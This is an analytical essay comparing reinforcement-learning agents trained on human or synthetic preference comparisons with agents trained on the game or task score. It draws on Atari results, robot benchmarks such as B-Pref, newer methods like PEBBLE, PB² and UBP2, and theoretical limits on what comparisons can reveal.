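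Much of that lead comes from a weak baseline. The expert was poor at Pong, and the demonstrations seem to have hurt the score-trained agent's performance. Hester and colleagues report that it scored 10.7 points with them and 16.7 without. The preference-trained agent's lead over the higher score is about 2 points.

Private Eye isn't a clear win for preferences either. Agents that only imitated the expert averaged 43,048 points, slightly more than those that also trained on the score. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations seriously damaged performance until Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations as labels. The expert's demonstrations therefore probably contributed more to the 52,000 points than the comparisons did.

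On Seaquest, by contrast, the ratio was 0.04 mainly because only the score-trained agent benefited from demonstrations. Without them, the preference-trained agent earned 1,000 points and the score-trained agent 1,863, a ratio of 0.54. With them, the score-trained agent rose to 12,362, while the preference-trained agent dropped to 500 and never learned to surface for air. On Hero, demonstrations helped both agents. The preference-trained agent earned 35,000 points, well short of the score-trained agent's 106,000 but above the 22,290 that a score-trained agent earned without demonstrations.

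### How fair the comparison is

Ibarz and colleagues warn that comparing these scores is unfair. The 6,800 labelled pairs cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68 per cent of a run, while the score-trained agent receives its reward at every step. They argue that a fair comparison would let the score-trained agent see the reward in only 1 per cent of its steps. They say such an agent would do very badly, but give no results.

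That test would show which agent makes better use of scarce feedback, but not how much performance an agent loses when comparisons replace a score that is always available. The full score is the right baseline for that question. The test might also be unfair to the score-trained agent, because the preference-trained agent has a reward model to fill in the unlabelled steps. A fairer test would give the score-trained agent a reward model too, fitted to a small sample of scores. Christiano and colleagues tried something close to this on Atari, and neither form of feedback was consistently better.

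The training conditions differed as well. The score-trained results match those that Hester and colleagues had already published, apart from rounding, and Ibarz and colleagues report no score-trained agent under their own conditions. Several differences could have affected the results:

- Hester and colleagues averaged the best stretch of 3 million steps over four runs. Ibarz and colleagues measured performance after 50 million steps and averaged three runs. Picking the best stretch favours the score-trained agents, particularly in games where performance fluctuates.
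- Hester and colleagues trained for 200 million steps. If they counted frames of the game, both sets of agents had the same amount of practice. If they counted the agent's decisions, the score-trained agents had four times as much.
- The score-trained agents learned from demonstrations for 750,000 batches of data before they started to play, the preference-trained agents for 80,000.
- Only the preference-trained agents played the modified games in which the endings are hidden.

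The score-trained agents didn't train on the exact score, either. Hester and colleagues found that clipping every reward to 1 took away an agent's reason to prefer 25,000 points to 10 in Private Eye. They replaced each reward r with

sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|)

where sign(r) is 1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 25,000 becomes 10.1. The larger reward still counts for more, but only about four times as much instead of 2,500 times. An agent that maximises the transformed rewards may pass up the best strategy for the original score, so these results needn't be the highest that score training could achieve.

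The number of runs is the weakest part of the evidence. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the 2017 method, reports that settings that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, succeeded in only one of three further runs. If a method has a one-in-three chance of working, three independent runs will all fail about 30 per cent of the time. A single run with human labels is even weaker evidence of how well human labels work on average.

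In Breakout, for example, the score depends heavily on whether an agent happens to discover the strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, and Ibarz and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same set-up. The difference between the 85 points in the table and the 100 points that agents reached without demonstrations may therefore not be meaningful. The gap between either score and 310 is less likely to be due to chance.

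Researchers kept the number of runs small because each one took a lot of computing time. The programmer needed about 10 hours on 16 processor cores to train one Pong agent, so three runs took 480 core-hours.

### What "superhuman" meant

OpenAI described the 2017 agents as "strong and sometimes superhuman", and Leike and colleagues also used "superhuman" for the agent that learned Enduro from human labels. The 2017 paper compares that agent with DQN, not with a human player.

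Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance on Pong and Enduro because their agents beat one person, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations. On Pong, the expert played three games, lost by 8 points on average, and tied at best. On Enduro, the expert played five games, averaged 641 points, and reached 803 at best. The agents scored 19 on Pong and 1,200 on Enduro.

The claim for Pong would also hold against the human reference scores of 9.3 and 14.6 in other papers, but beating one game tester over a handful of games is a much weaker achievement than beating the best human players. By the same standard, the claim could extend to Breakout, where the preference-trained agents averaged 85 points and the expert's best game was 79. The expert scored higher in the other six games, by the widest margin on Seaquest, where the agents earned less than 1 per cent of the expert's average.

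Hester and colleagues report that their score-trained agents surpassed the human expert's best game in 14 of 42 games, including four of the nine in the table (Breakout, Enduro, Hero and Pong). Preference-trained agents beat the expert's best result in three of those nine. The two methods therefore differ much more in how many points they earn than in how often they beat the expert.

Since the expert wasn't the judge, "superhuman" here means only better than the person the agent had imitated.

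### Four sources of failure

A low score could mean that the reward model fitted the labels poorly, the agent failed to maximise the predicted reward, the judge made mistakes, or the judge wanted something other than points. Ibarz and colleagues tried to tell these four causes apart.

To check the reward model's fit, Ibarz and colleagues compared its loss with the lowest value possible. Each tie adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, because the best prediction for a tie is 50–50. If 60 per cent of the labels were ties, the average loss couldn't fall below 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.416. The loss came close to its minimum on BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Hero, Qbert and Seaquest it stayed 50 to 100 per cent above the minimum.

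A reward model can fit the labels poorly and still be useful for training. The fit looked worst on Enduro, with a loss more than four times the limit, yet the agents learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, in which case the program records a preference instead of a tie. The reward model missed many of these small differences but detected important events such as crashes.

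Ibarz and colleagues also plotted predicted reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two matched perfectly, up to scale and offset, the points would lie on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the match was reasonably good in most games, especially over the longer stretches. They conclude that a badly fitted reward model didn't cause the low scores in those games.

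The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. For each game, the plot shows only the reward model from the most successful of the three runs, tested on the behaviour of an agent that had already finished training. The reward models from the other two runs may have been worse. A model can also be accurate for familiar behaviour and badly wrong for behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet, as the experiments with frozen reward models showed.

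If training fails with a sound reward model, the agent is the likely cause. On Enduro in 2017, for example, the policy-gradient agent failed with the real score too. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a less obvious case. Training failed for a couple of months, although the reward model predicted preferences accurately, because the code rescaled rewards and pixel values incorrectly. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn from it.

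A gap between agents trained on human labels and agents trained on synthetic labels could come from the judges' mistakes or from their having aims other than a high score. To separate the two, Ibarz and colleagues corrupted a known share of the synthetic labels. Their human judges had made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. Corrupting synthetic labels at such rates had little effect in most games but substantially lowered performance on Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes explain part of the poor result with human labels there. Mistakes probably explain little of the gap on Pong and Breakout, where the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points and the agents learned accordingly.

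## What later benchmarks show about the gap

Researchers have since improved on the learning algorithms that the 2017 and 2018 agents used, so part of those agents' shortfall may have come from the algorithms rather than the comparisons. On simulated robots, newer preference-trained agents come close to score-trained ones when every label is correct. Wrong labels can still greatly reduce performance, and most recent studies compare their methods with older preference methods rather than with training on the score.

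### How PEBBLE changed the training loop

Many later methods build on PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021. It fits a reward model to comparisons much as Christiano and colleagues did, but changes the rest of the procedure in two ways.

PEBBLE lets the agent explore before anyone labels anything. A robot that moves its joints at random mostly twitches and falls, so the first clips look alike and a judge can't convey much by choosing between them. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore trains on a reward that needs no judge:

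r = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here s is the robot's current state, sₖ is the k-th most similar state in a sample of the states it has already visited, and ‖s − sₖ‖ is the distance between them. The reward is high when the robot does something unlike what it has done before, so the first comparisons cover a wider range of movements. Ibarz and colleagues had addressed the same problem with demonstrations, which require an expert.

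The second change is to reuse old experience. The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 learn from a batch of steps and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps past steps in memory and learns from them many times, so the agent needs less practice.

Stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each change. Ibarz and colleagues' agents avoided this problem by not storing rewards.

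These changes give the judge better clips to compare and let the agent learn more from each step, but they don't add information to a comparison. They can therefore narrow a gap caused by poor exploration or inefficient learning, but not one caused by what comparisons leave out.

### Six simulated judges

B-Pref, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, has four simulated tasks. Two require a robot to walk, one with two legs and the other with four. The other two come from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, and require a robot arm to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. The benchmark compares PEBBLE with PrefPPO, which updates the 2017 method with PPO, a newer policy-gradient algorithm. Each result is the interquartile mean of ten runs, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest.

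The simulated judges all start from the Bradley-Terry formula with the factor β, which is larger for a more consistent judge. The totals in the formula are weighted sums of the true reward in each clip. A step's weight is γ raised to the number of steps that remain until the end of the clip, so a γ below 1 makes early steps count for less. The six judges are:

- **Oracle.** It always picks the clip with more true reward.
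- **Stochastic.** With β = 1, it answers almost at random when the totals are close and almost always correctly when they are far apart.
- **Mistaken.** It gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, even on obvious pairs.
- **Myopic.** With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 per cent of the weight.
- **Skipping.** It discards a pair if neither clip earns enough reward.
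- **Tie-calling.** It records a tie if the two totals are close.

For the last two judges, the threshold is 10 per cent of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves. A walker that averages 500 points over 1,000 steps earns about 25 points in a 50-step clip, so the tie-calling judge records a tie when two clips differ by less than 2.5 points.

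Lee and colleagues report most results as normalised returns, but use success rates for the arm tasks. The score-trained agents also went through the exploration phase, so that phase can't explain a difference between them and the preference-trained agents. With correct labels, PEBBLE and PrefPPO both performed fairly well, and PEBBLE did better on most tasks, particularly those with the arm. When judges gave wrong answers, by mistake or because of the stochastic formula, both methods often did poorly.

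The good results took between 500 and 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks, similar to the robot experiments of 2017, but 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. At three to five seconds each, 20,000 comparisons would take a person 17 to 28 hours.

On the four-legged robot, judges that could skip a comparison or call a tie were more useful than the oracle, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. This is probably because the oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model is trained to treat a negligible difference as a real preference.

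Lee and colleagues tried asking the judge more questions early in training, more questions late, and the same number throughout. In most tasks, neither uneven schedule gave a large gain over the even one.

They also tried to correct for wrong labels by softening each label from 1 or 0 to 0.95 or 0.05, citing the 2017 method. This barely helped a walker trained on 500 labels from the mistaken judge. But the 2017 method corrects the predicted probability, not the label, and the two corrections differ most when the reward model strongly disagrees with a wrong label. Suppose the reward model scores clip 1 higher than clip 2 by 10, and the judge wrongly picks clip 2. The 2017 correction limits the loss to 3.0, while softened labels give a loss of 9.5, close to the uncorrected 10. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original correction would have failed.

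### What wrong labels cost

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, give the clearest numbers for the gap, because they trained SAC on the true reward as well. Their own method adds prior knowledge to the reward model:

predicted reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior reward is a rough guess at the goal, made before training. The correction is a neural network fitted to comparisons, and its output stays between −1 and 1. The network also receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn when the prior is misleading.

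The experiments used three kinds of prior. The first was a handwritten formula that rewards the arm for getting closer to the object and the object for getting closer to its target. The second was a reward function that the language model GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task. The third was a reward model fitted to 50 demonstrations.

The table gives success rates on the button-pressing task. All the labels are synthetic. In the second row, the stochastic result comes from PEBBLE and the other two from Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a later preference method.

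| Source of the reward | Stochastic judge | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Comparisons alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Comparisons and handwritten prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Comparisons and GPT-5 prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Comparisons and imitation prior | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The agent trained only on comparisons from a stochastic judge reached 72 per cent of the score-trained agent's success rate. Another preference-trained agent reached only 16 per cent when one label in ten was wrong. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the PEBBLE agents trained for 300,000 steps and the MRN agents for 500,000, but the type of error probably matters too. A stochastic judge mostly errs when the clips are almost equally good, which does little harm, whereas a mistaken judge sometimes prefers a clip in which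 the arm misses the button to one in which the arm presses it.

A success rate of 16 per cent is also far worse than the results on Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues corrupted labels at similar rates with little effect in most games. They used the correction that limits the loss from any one answer, whereas the loss Cao and colleagues give has no such limit. The number of labels may matter as well. Cao and colleagues used 5,000 labels on Meta-World tasks in their main experiments but only 100 in another MRN experiment on this task, and they don't state which number applies to the table. With 100 labels, a few mistakes could easily distort the reward model.

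Prior knowledge almost closed the gap when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The comparisons still contributed, since agents trained on a prior alone never succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time in a separate test on two tasks. Agents even reached 100 per cent success when the handwritten prior was inverted, because the learned correction linked low values of the prior to preferred behaviour.

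However, a useful prior gives the agent information about the goal that it would otherwise have to learn from the judge. The GPT-5 prompt contained the task's source code without the reward function. For the walking robot, it still included the target speed and standing height. Like the 2018 results that used demonstrations, these results show how well an agent can do with comparisons and extra help, not with comparisons alone.

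A handwritten or GPT-5 prior helps most when labels are scarce. When Cao and colleagues cut comparisons per session from 50 to 5, and so the total from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent. Agents with either prior stayed at 85 per cent or above.

The same pattern held on a physical robot arm. Cao and colleagues trained agents in simulation, with synthetic labels, and then ran them on the arm without further training. After 800,000 training steps, PEBBLE succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at pushing a block, against 95 per cent for an agent with a prior. On the harder task of picking up the block, PEBBLE never succeeded, while the agent with a prior succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts. PEBBLE had received 8,000 comparisons by that point, at 50 every 5,000 steps, so its failure wasn't due to a small budget.

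### Better exploration

A preference-trained agent can get stuck because of the order in which it learns. When early labels favour one kind of behaviour, the agent concentrates on it, the next clips all show variations of it, and the judge never sees the better alternative. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) demonstrates this in a maze. After 20 comparisons, an agent trained with a recent method, query-policy alignment (QPA), was still in a poor region that the first four comparisons had favoured.

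PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus for being different, which works as follows:

1. A neural network called the discriminator looks at a state and guesses which of the three agents produced it.
2. The other two agents earn more when the discriminator recognises them, so they learn to visit different places.
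3. They receive this bonus only while their predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, which keeps them from being different but useless.
4. After each round of labels, they copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stops for about 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward model.

In the maze, one of the three agents found a better route. Comparing its clips with the other agents' clips trained the reward model to favour that route, and the other two agents learned to take it. With 20 labels, PB² averaged 146 points and QPA 111. With eight labels, PB² did worse than QPA, 19 points against 31, although the results varied widely over the five runs.

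Driss and colleagues also tested four locomotion tasks with ten runs each. The budgets were 100 synthetic labels for a running cheetah and a walking two-legged robot, 250 for the two-legged robot running, and 1,000 for a walking four-legged robot. PB² and QPA performed about equally well when the labels were perfect, but not when the simulated judge chose at random between clips whose totals were within 10 per cent of each other. On the two-legged walking task, PB² then scored about 750, QPA 400 and PEBBLE 350. Agents that behave differently produce clips that are easier to tell apart, so fewer labels are chosen at random.

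Together with the B-Pref results, this suggests that close comparisons do more harm when a judge has to pick a winner than when the judge can declare a tie.

Driss and colleagues compare PB² only with other preference-trained agents, so they don't measure the remaining gap with score-trained agents. The walking robot can earn at most one point per step over 1,000 steps, so 750 is three-quarters of the maximum. A score-trained agent may also fall short of 1,000.

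*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent plan. The agent learns to predict how its actions will change the scene, the reward for each step and the reward that will follow later. Before acting, it simulates hundreds of action sequences of 7 or 11 steps. It favours those with high predicted reward and adds a bonus where its models' predictions differ, since trying those actions will teach it something. It carries out only the first action, then plans again. Once the label budget is used up, an ordinary policy replaces the planner.

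The experiments covered ten Meta-World tasks, with 500 to 10,000 synthetic labels and 10 or 15 runs per task. The table shows four of them. The plain planner has neither the bonuses nor UBP2's rule for choosing which pairs to label. The last column gives the better result from MRN and RUNE, two preference methods that don't plan. RUNE adds a bonus where reward models disagree.

| Task | Labels | UBP2 | Plain planner | Best method without planning |
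|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 97.8% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7% | 43.7% | 38.1% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 5,000 | 36.4% | 1.1% | 35.5% |
| Hammer a nail | 10,000 | 29.9% | 14.8% | 7.5% |

These are average success rates over a million steps of training, not final ones. An agent that failed for the first half of training and always succeeded afterwards would score 50 per cent. The low figures for the hammer and the puck therefore mean that the agents learned late, unreliably or not at all, and don't show the highest success rate they could reach.

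Across all ten tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1 per cent, against 62.6 for the plain planner and about 61 for each of the other two methods. When Nabail and colleagues removed the bonus for uncertainty about the reward, UBP2's average barely changed, at 75.5, but it fell to 69.8 when they instead removed the bonus for uncertainty about how the scene would respond to actions. Most of these reduced versions had only five runs, but the results suggest that exploring the physics of the task mattered more than exploring the judge's preferences.

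If so, the same improvement could also help an agent that trains on the score, and the gap might stay as wide. Comparing UBP2 with TD-MPC2, the score-trained planner it is based on, would test this, but Nabail and colleagues compare UBP2 only with preference-trained agents.

How the agent chose its questions also affected the average, which fell to 69.3 per cent without UBP2's rule of favouring pairs with high predicted preference and high uncertainty. This is stronger evidence for careful selection than the earlier experiments gave, though careful selection may speed up learning without producing a better final agent. Selection rules don't transfer reliably between tasks. Rules based on uncertainty, including entropy, worked best for the four-legged robot in B-Pref, but Nabail and colleagues measured an average success rate of only 0.1 per cent with entropy on a door-opening task.

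### Five volunteers and 400 comparisons

These results all come from synthetic labels, but Cao and colleagues also ran one experiment with people, in which a simulated arm had to open a window. Five volunteers watched pairs of clips side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose one. They answered 20 questions every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. Over five runs, an agent with a simple prior, the distance between the hand and the object, learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE.

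The volunteers could also see each clip's total reward above the animation. Cao and colleagues meant it only as a rough guide, but anyone who was unsure could pick the clip with the higher number. The labels therefore weren't independent of the score, and they may have matched it more often than labels from people who saw only the robot. Cao and colleagues also asked the volunteers to avoid ties. The experiment had no score-trained agent, so it shows which of two preference methods makes better use of 400 labels but not how far either is from matching score training.

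Human labels can work nearly as well as scripted ones on such tasks. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the average score was 4 per cent lower with human labels than with scripted ones. But similar results on robot movement, where progress is easy to see, are weak evidence about games in which a person may not know what earns points.

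### Why the robot results don't carry over to every game

The robot tasks have dense rewards, which means that the agent earns something at almost every step and earns more as it gets closer to the goal. For the two-legged walker, the reward for a step is

posture × (5 × speed + 1) / 6

where posture and speed both lie between 0 and 1. A robot that stands perfectly upright without moving already earns a sixth of the maximum. Two clips therefore almost always differ in true reward, even if neither robot can walk yet, and a synthetic label can indicate which one is closer to walking.

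In a game with sparse rewards, most early clips contain no points, so most early synthetic labels are ties. More ties don't help an agent that has never reached its first reward, as the 2018 results on Montezuma's Revenge showed. Lee and colleagues deliberately left sparse rewards out of B-Pref to study preference learning without the added difficulty of exploration. Good results with an oracle on B-Pref's tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well preference learning would work in sparse-reward games.

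Human labels could do better than synthetic ones here, because a person can recognise progress before any points appear, as the people judging Enduro did in 2017. The robot benchmarks can't measure this advantage because their dense rewards already give the program most of the information about progress that a person would.

The studies also differ in whether agents learned from images. Lee and colleagues gave their agents exact positions and velocities. Cao and colleagues tested two arm tasks with camera images and synthetic labels. Their best agents came close to score-trained ones, but had a prior and an image-processing network trained on 100 demonstrations. Nabail and colleagues tested two locomotion tasks from images, and UBP2 beat all the methods without planning on one task but lost to one of them on the other. Neither team used human labels for these tests, and none of the four studies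 includes an Atari game.

Score-trained Atari agents have since improved a great deal. On Breakout, the preference-trained agents of 2018 earned at best 36 per cent of the points that a comparable score-trained agent earned, and only about 12 per cent of what a score-trained agent from 2019 earned. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind introduced Agent57, the first program to beat the standard human reference score on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. Those games include Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, on which both preference-trained and score-trained agents had failed without demonstrations. Agent57 also trained on far more than the 200 million frames that Ibarz and colleagues allowed.

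The newer agent has a better learning algorithm as well as access to the score, so the lower ratio on Breakout doesn't mean that comparisons have become a worse source of reward. The 36 per cent figure gives a fairer idea of how much using comparisons reduced performance with the methods of 2018. To measure the reduction with current methods, researchers would have to train one of the newer Atari algorithms twice, once on the score and once on a reward model, with the same amount of practice each time.

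## Information that a comparison does not carry

A preference label records which of two clips is better, but not by how much. If one clip earns 10 points and the other 11, the label marks the second clip as better, and it would be the same if the second clip earned 100. A score-trained agent receives the points themselves, which a preference-trained agent can't recover from the labels even with a better learning algorithm.

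A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. A person who takes three to five seconds per answer gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that an hour of a person's time yields a few hundred bits.

Comparisons don't show how large a reward is, but agents trained on a score don't always get that information either. On Atari, for example, reward clipping makes a big bonus count no more than a single point. The missing information can explain a performance gap only where the score-trained agent had it and needed it.

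### Numbers in place of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested whether numerical scores would work better than comparisons. A program scored each clip with its total true reward, and they fitted the reward model to these scores by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 synthetic labels and five runs, comparisons worked much better than scores.

This is surprising, because two totals always show which clip is better, so they contain all the information in a comparison and more. Christiano and colleagues think the totals were hard for the reward model to fit because the rewards varied widely in scale. Predicting 990 for a clip that earned 1,000 adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 5 for a clip that earned 1 adds only 16. Large totals can therefore dominate training even when the small ones matter more to a robot that is just starting to learn.

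On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better, although the results often differed considerably. This is weak evidence about the value of knowing a reward's size, because Christiano and colleagues had clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only their sign. They couldn't clip the rewards on the robot tasks, because their relative sizes matter there.

Scores from people would also be noisier than scores from a program. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, and this was their main reason for using comparisons.

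### Seaquest

In Seaquest, the submarine also picks up divers, and the player earns a bonus for surfacing with them. The preference-trained agents of 2018 never learned to surface.

One likely cause is that the reward model did not learn the value of surfacing with divers. Suppose that an enemy is worth 20 points and a full load of divers 1,000, and that a submarine can shoot at most three enemies in a 1.7-second clip. A clip with the bonus would beat every clip without it, whether the bonus were 1,000 points or 100. Even error-free labels can therefore show only that the bonus is worth more than three enemies, not whether it is worth five or fifty. The difference matters because collecting the divers takes time that the agent could spend shooting. If it could shoot 20 enemies in that time, the rescue is worth making for 1,000 points but not for 100.

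The other cause, which probably mattered more, is that the game endings were hidden, so these agents received only a small penalty for running out of air. The score-trained agents didn't get the full size of the bonus either, because Hester and colleagues compressed each reward with a logarithm. With the invented numbers above, a 20-point enemy becomes 3.0 and a 1,000-point bonus becomes 6.9, so the bonus counts as little more than two enemies. When both had demonstrations, an agent trained on such a compressed reward still earned about 25 times as many points as the preference-trained one. Training an agent on the score with the endings hidden would show how much of the difference comes from the modified game.

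### Games with few points

When points are rare, many synthetic labels are ties. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100 chance of earning a point, independently of the others. If the program compared single steps, neither step would earn a point in 98 per cent of pairs. A 25-step clip has a 22 per cent chance of containing a point, so the share of pairs with no points falls to about 60 per cent. This is one reason to compare clips instead of single steps. Christiano and colleagues (2017) report that such ties never made up a large majority of the data in their seven games.

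Ties are useful as long as they aren't too common. A tie between two clips in which the agent scores no points trains the reward model to give them equal totals, which helps it ignore irrelevant details such as the position of a harmless object. But if every label is a tie, a reward model that predicts the same number everywhere fits the labels perfectly and gives the agent nothing to learn from.

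A score-trained agent learns nothing from the score until it earns its first points, as on Montezuma's Revenge. After that, it receives every point at the step where it earns it. A preference-trained agent gets direct feedback on an event only if somebody compares a clip that contains it. Since the labels of 2018 covered less than 1 per cent of an agent's steps, a valuable event that happens 100 times during training would appear in fewer than one labelled clip on average if the program draws clips at random. The reward model can still recognise the event if it resembles something in the labelled clips, but a rare event may not resemble anything in them.

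### A choice that a ranking cannot settle

More labels would make the judge more likely to see a rare event, but they wouldn't reveal the size of a difference if the judge never makes a mistake.

Suppose outcome A is worth 0, outcome B is worth x and outcome C is worth 1. The agent can have B for certain or toss a coin for A or C. The coin toss is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it if x is 0.4 and refuse it if x is 0.6. An error-free judge prefers C to B and B to A in both cases, so the agent can't learn which choice is better from comparisons of these outcomes, however many it gets. If it guesses wrong, it loses 0.1 on average in either case, and close to 0.5 when x is near 0 or 1.

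In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove an impossibility result, Lemma 3, using an example with three outcomes. The outcomes could be worth −1, 0 and 0.5, or −0.5, 0 and 1. Both sets of values rank the outcomes in the same order, so error-free comparisons can't distinguish them. But a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes averages −0.25 with the first set and 0.25 with the second, so the middle outcome, worth 0, is better than the toss in the first case and worse in the second. No number of comparisons removes this uncertainty, so the plateau is a true one.

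A ranking is enough if the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty and the judge compares whole games, because the agent then only has to find the top-ranked outcome. It needs to know how much better one outcome is than another when its actions have uncertain results or when judges compare short clips. With clips, a game's value is a sum of many small parts, so the agent has to know, for example, how many enemies a bonus is worth.

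### What a judge's mistakes reveal

The mistakes real judges make can show how much better one outcome is than another, which a single comparison does not record. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge errs more often when two outcomes are closer in value, so a higher share of wrong answers indicates a smaller difference.

The table applies this to outcomes A and B, where β is again the judge's consistency. The last column is a rough estimate of how many independent answers it takes to tell x = 0.4 from x = 0.6 correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

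| Judge | Prefers B to A if x = 0.4 | Prefers B to A if x = 0.6 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic (β = 1) | 59.9% | 64.6% | 1,150 |
| Fairly consistent (β = 5) | 88.1% | 95.3% | 150 |
| Very consistent (β = 20) | 99.97% | 99.999% | 9,000 |
| Error-free | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

A moderately consistent judge is the most useful here. An erratic judge's answers are mostly noise, and a very consistent judge makes so few mistakes that counting them takes thousands of answers.

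The agent can decide whether to take the coin toss without knowing β. If the judge prefers B to A more reliably than C to B, then B is closer in value to C than to A, so x is above 0.5 and the agent should take B. The same reasoning works with any curve in place of the Bradley-Terry one, as long as equal differences give equal probabilities and larger differences give higher probabilities.

Comparisons alone are not enough for a gamble with uneven odds, because the agent has to know how much larger one difference in value is than the other. That depends on the shape of the link function, the curve that relates differences in value to how often the judge prefers the better outcome. In Lemma 2, Wang and colleagues consider a judge who prefers the best outcome to the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle to the worst 80 per cent, and the best to the worst 90.3 per cent. The logistic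 curve of the Bradley-Terry formula fits these figures if the first two differences are 0.847 and 1.386, but a curve made of straight lines fits them equally well with differences of 0.2 and 0.3. A gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth taking over a certain middle outcome only if the chance of the best exceeds 62 per cent under the logistic curve, or 60 per cent under the other.

When the odds are between those two figures, nobody can tell from the comparisons which choice is right. (The proof has 0.39 and 0.61 as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, but at those values both curves favour the middle outcome. The example works if the two numbers are swapped.) Choosing wrongly loses only about 1 per cent of the distance between the worst and the best outcome, compared with 17 per cent in the error-free example of Lemma 3. Getting the curve slightly wrong may therefore do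 much less harm than having a judge who never errs, although a worse mismatch could do more harm.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

If the curve is known, the whole procedure can run in reverse. Wang and colleagues describe an interface that sits between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and supplies the rewards that the algorithm expects:

1. The agent plays one game at random, which becomes the reference. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
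2. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward for a game, the interface checks what the remaining candidates predict for the difference between that game and the reference. If they nearly agree, it returns the prediction and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, the judge compares the game with the reference many times.
4. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference. With the logistic curve, a game that wins 73.1 per cent of the comparisons is worth 1 more than the reference.
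5. It discards the candidates that fit the accumulated results badly.

The rewards are all relative to the reference game. This doesn't change which policy is best, because it subtracts the same number from every game's total.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also assumes that the curve is known, passes through one half when the rewards are equal, and has a slope of at least some positive number α over the whole range of possible reward differences. The second assumption is there because the best policy can be impossible to identify when the curve is unknown or flat (Lemmas 2 and 3).

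Under these assumptions, Theorem 4 establishes that the agent comes within any chosen distance ε of the best possible return, with high probability. It needs no more practice than the same algorithm would with real rewards. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most

d² / (α² g²)

Here d measures how complicated the set of candidate rewards is, roughly by the number of wrong guesses it can take to identify the right one. The quantity g is the largest error in the rewards at which the algorithm still comes within ε of the best return. The number of comparisons doesn't depend on how long the agent trains, because the interface stops requesting them once the candidate rewards agree.

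When the theorem's assumptions hold, a finite number of comparisons is therefore enough to reduce the shortfall below any level above zero. If an agent stops improving no matter how many labels it gets, either an assumption has failed or the learning procedure is worse than the one in the theorem.

The theorem needs many independent answers to the same question, but a person who sees the same two clips again will probably repeat the first answer. Different people will give more varied answers, but their disagreements may reflect different tastes instead of a small difference in reward. Wang and colleagues discuss an extension in which a judge ranks many items at once, but they think it improbable that one person would rank several copies of the same two items independently. Christiano and colleagues avoided repeated questions by using a neural network to pool answers about similar clips,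 but the theorem doesn't cover that method.

### Where the curve is flat

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of comparisons is practical. The bound contains 1/α², and the logistic curve is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other. The last column of the table shows how much larger the bound becomes if α has to be as low as the slope at the given difference between the options.

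| Reward difference | Judge prefers the better option | Slope of the curve | Bound on comparisons, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 30 million |

At a difference of 10, the judge picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a difference of 11, about once in 60,000. Telling these differences apart requires counting very rare mistakes, so in practice the judge is error-free and Lemma 3 applies.

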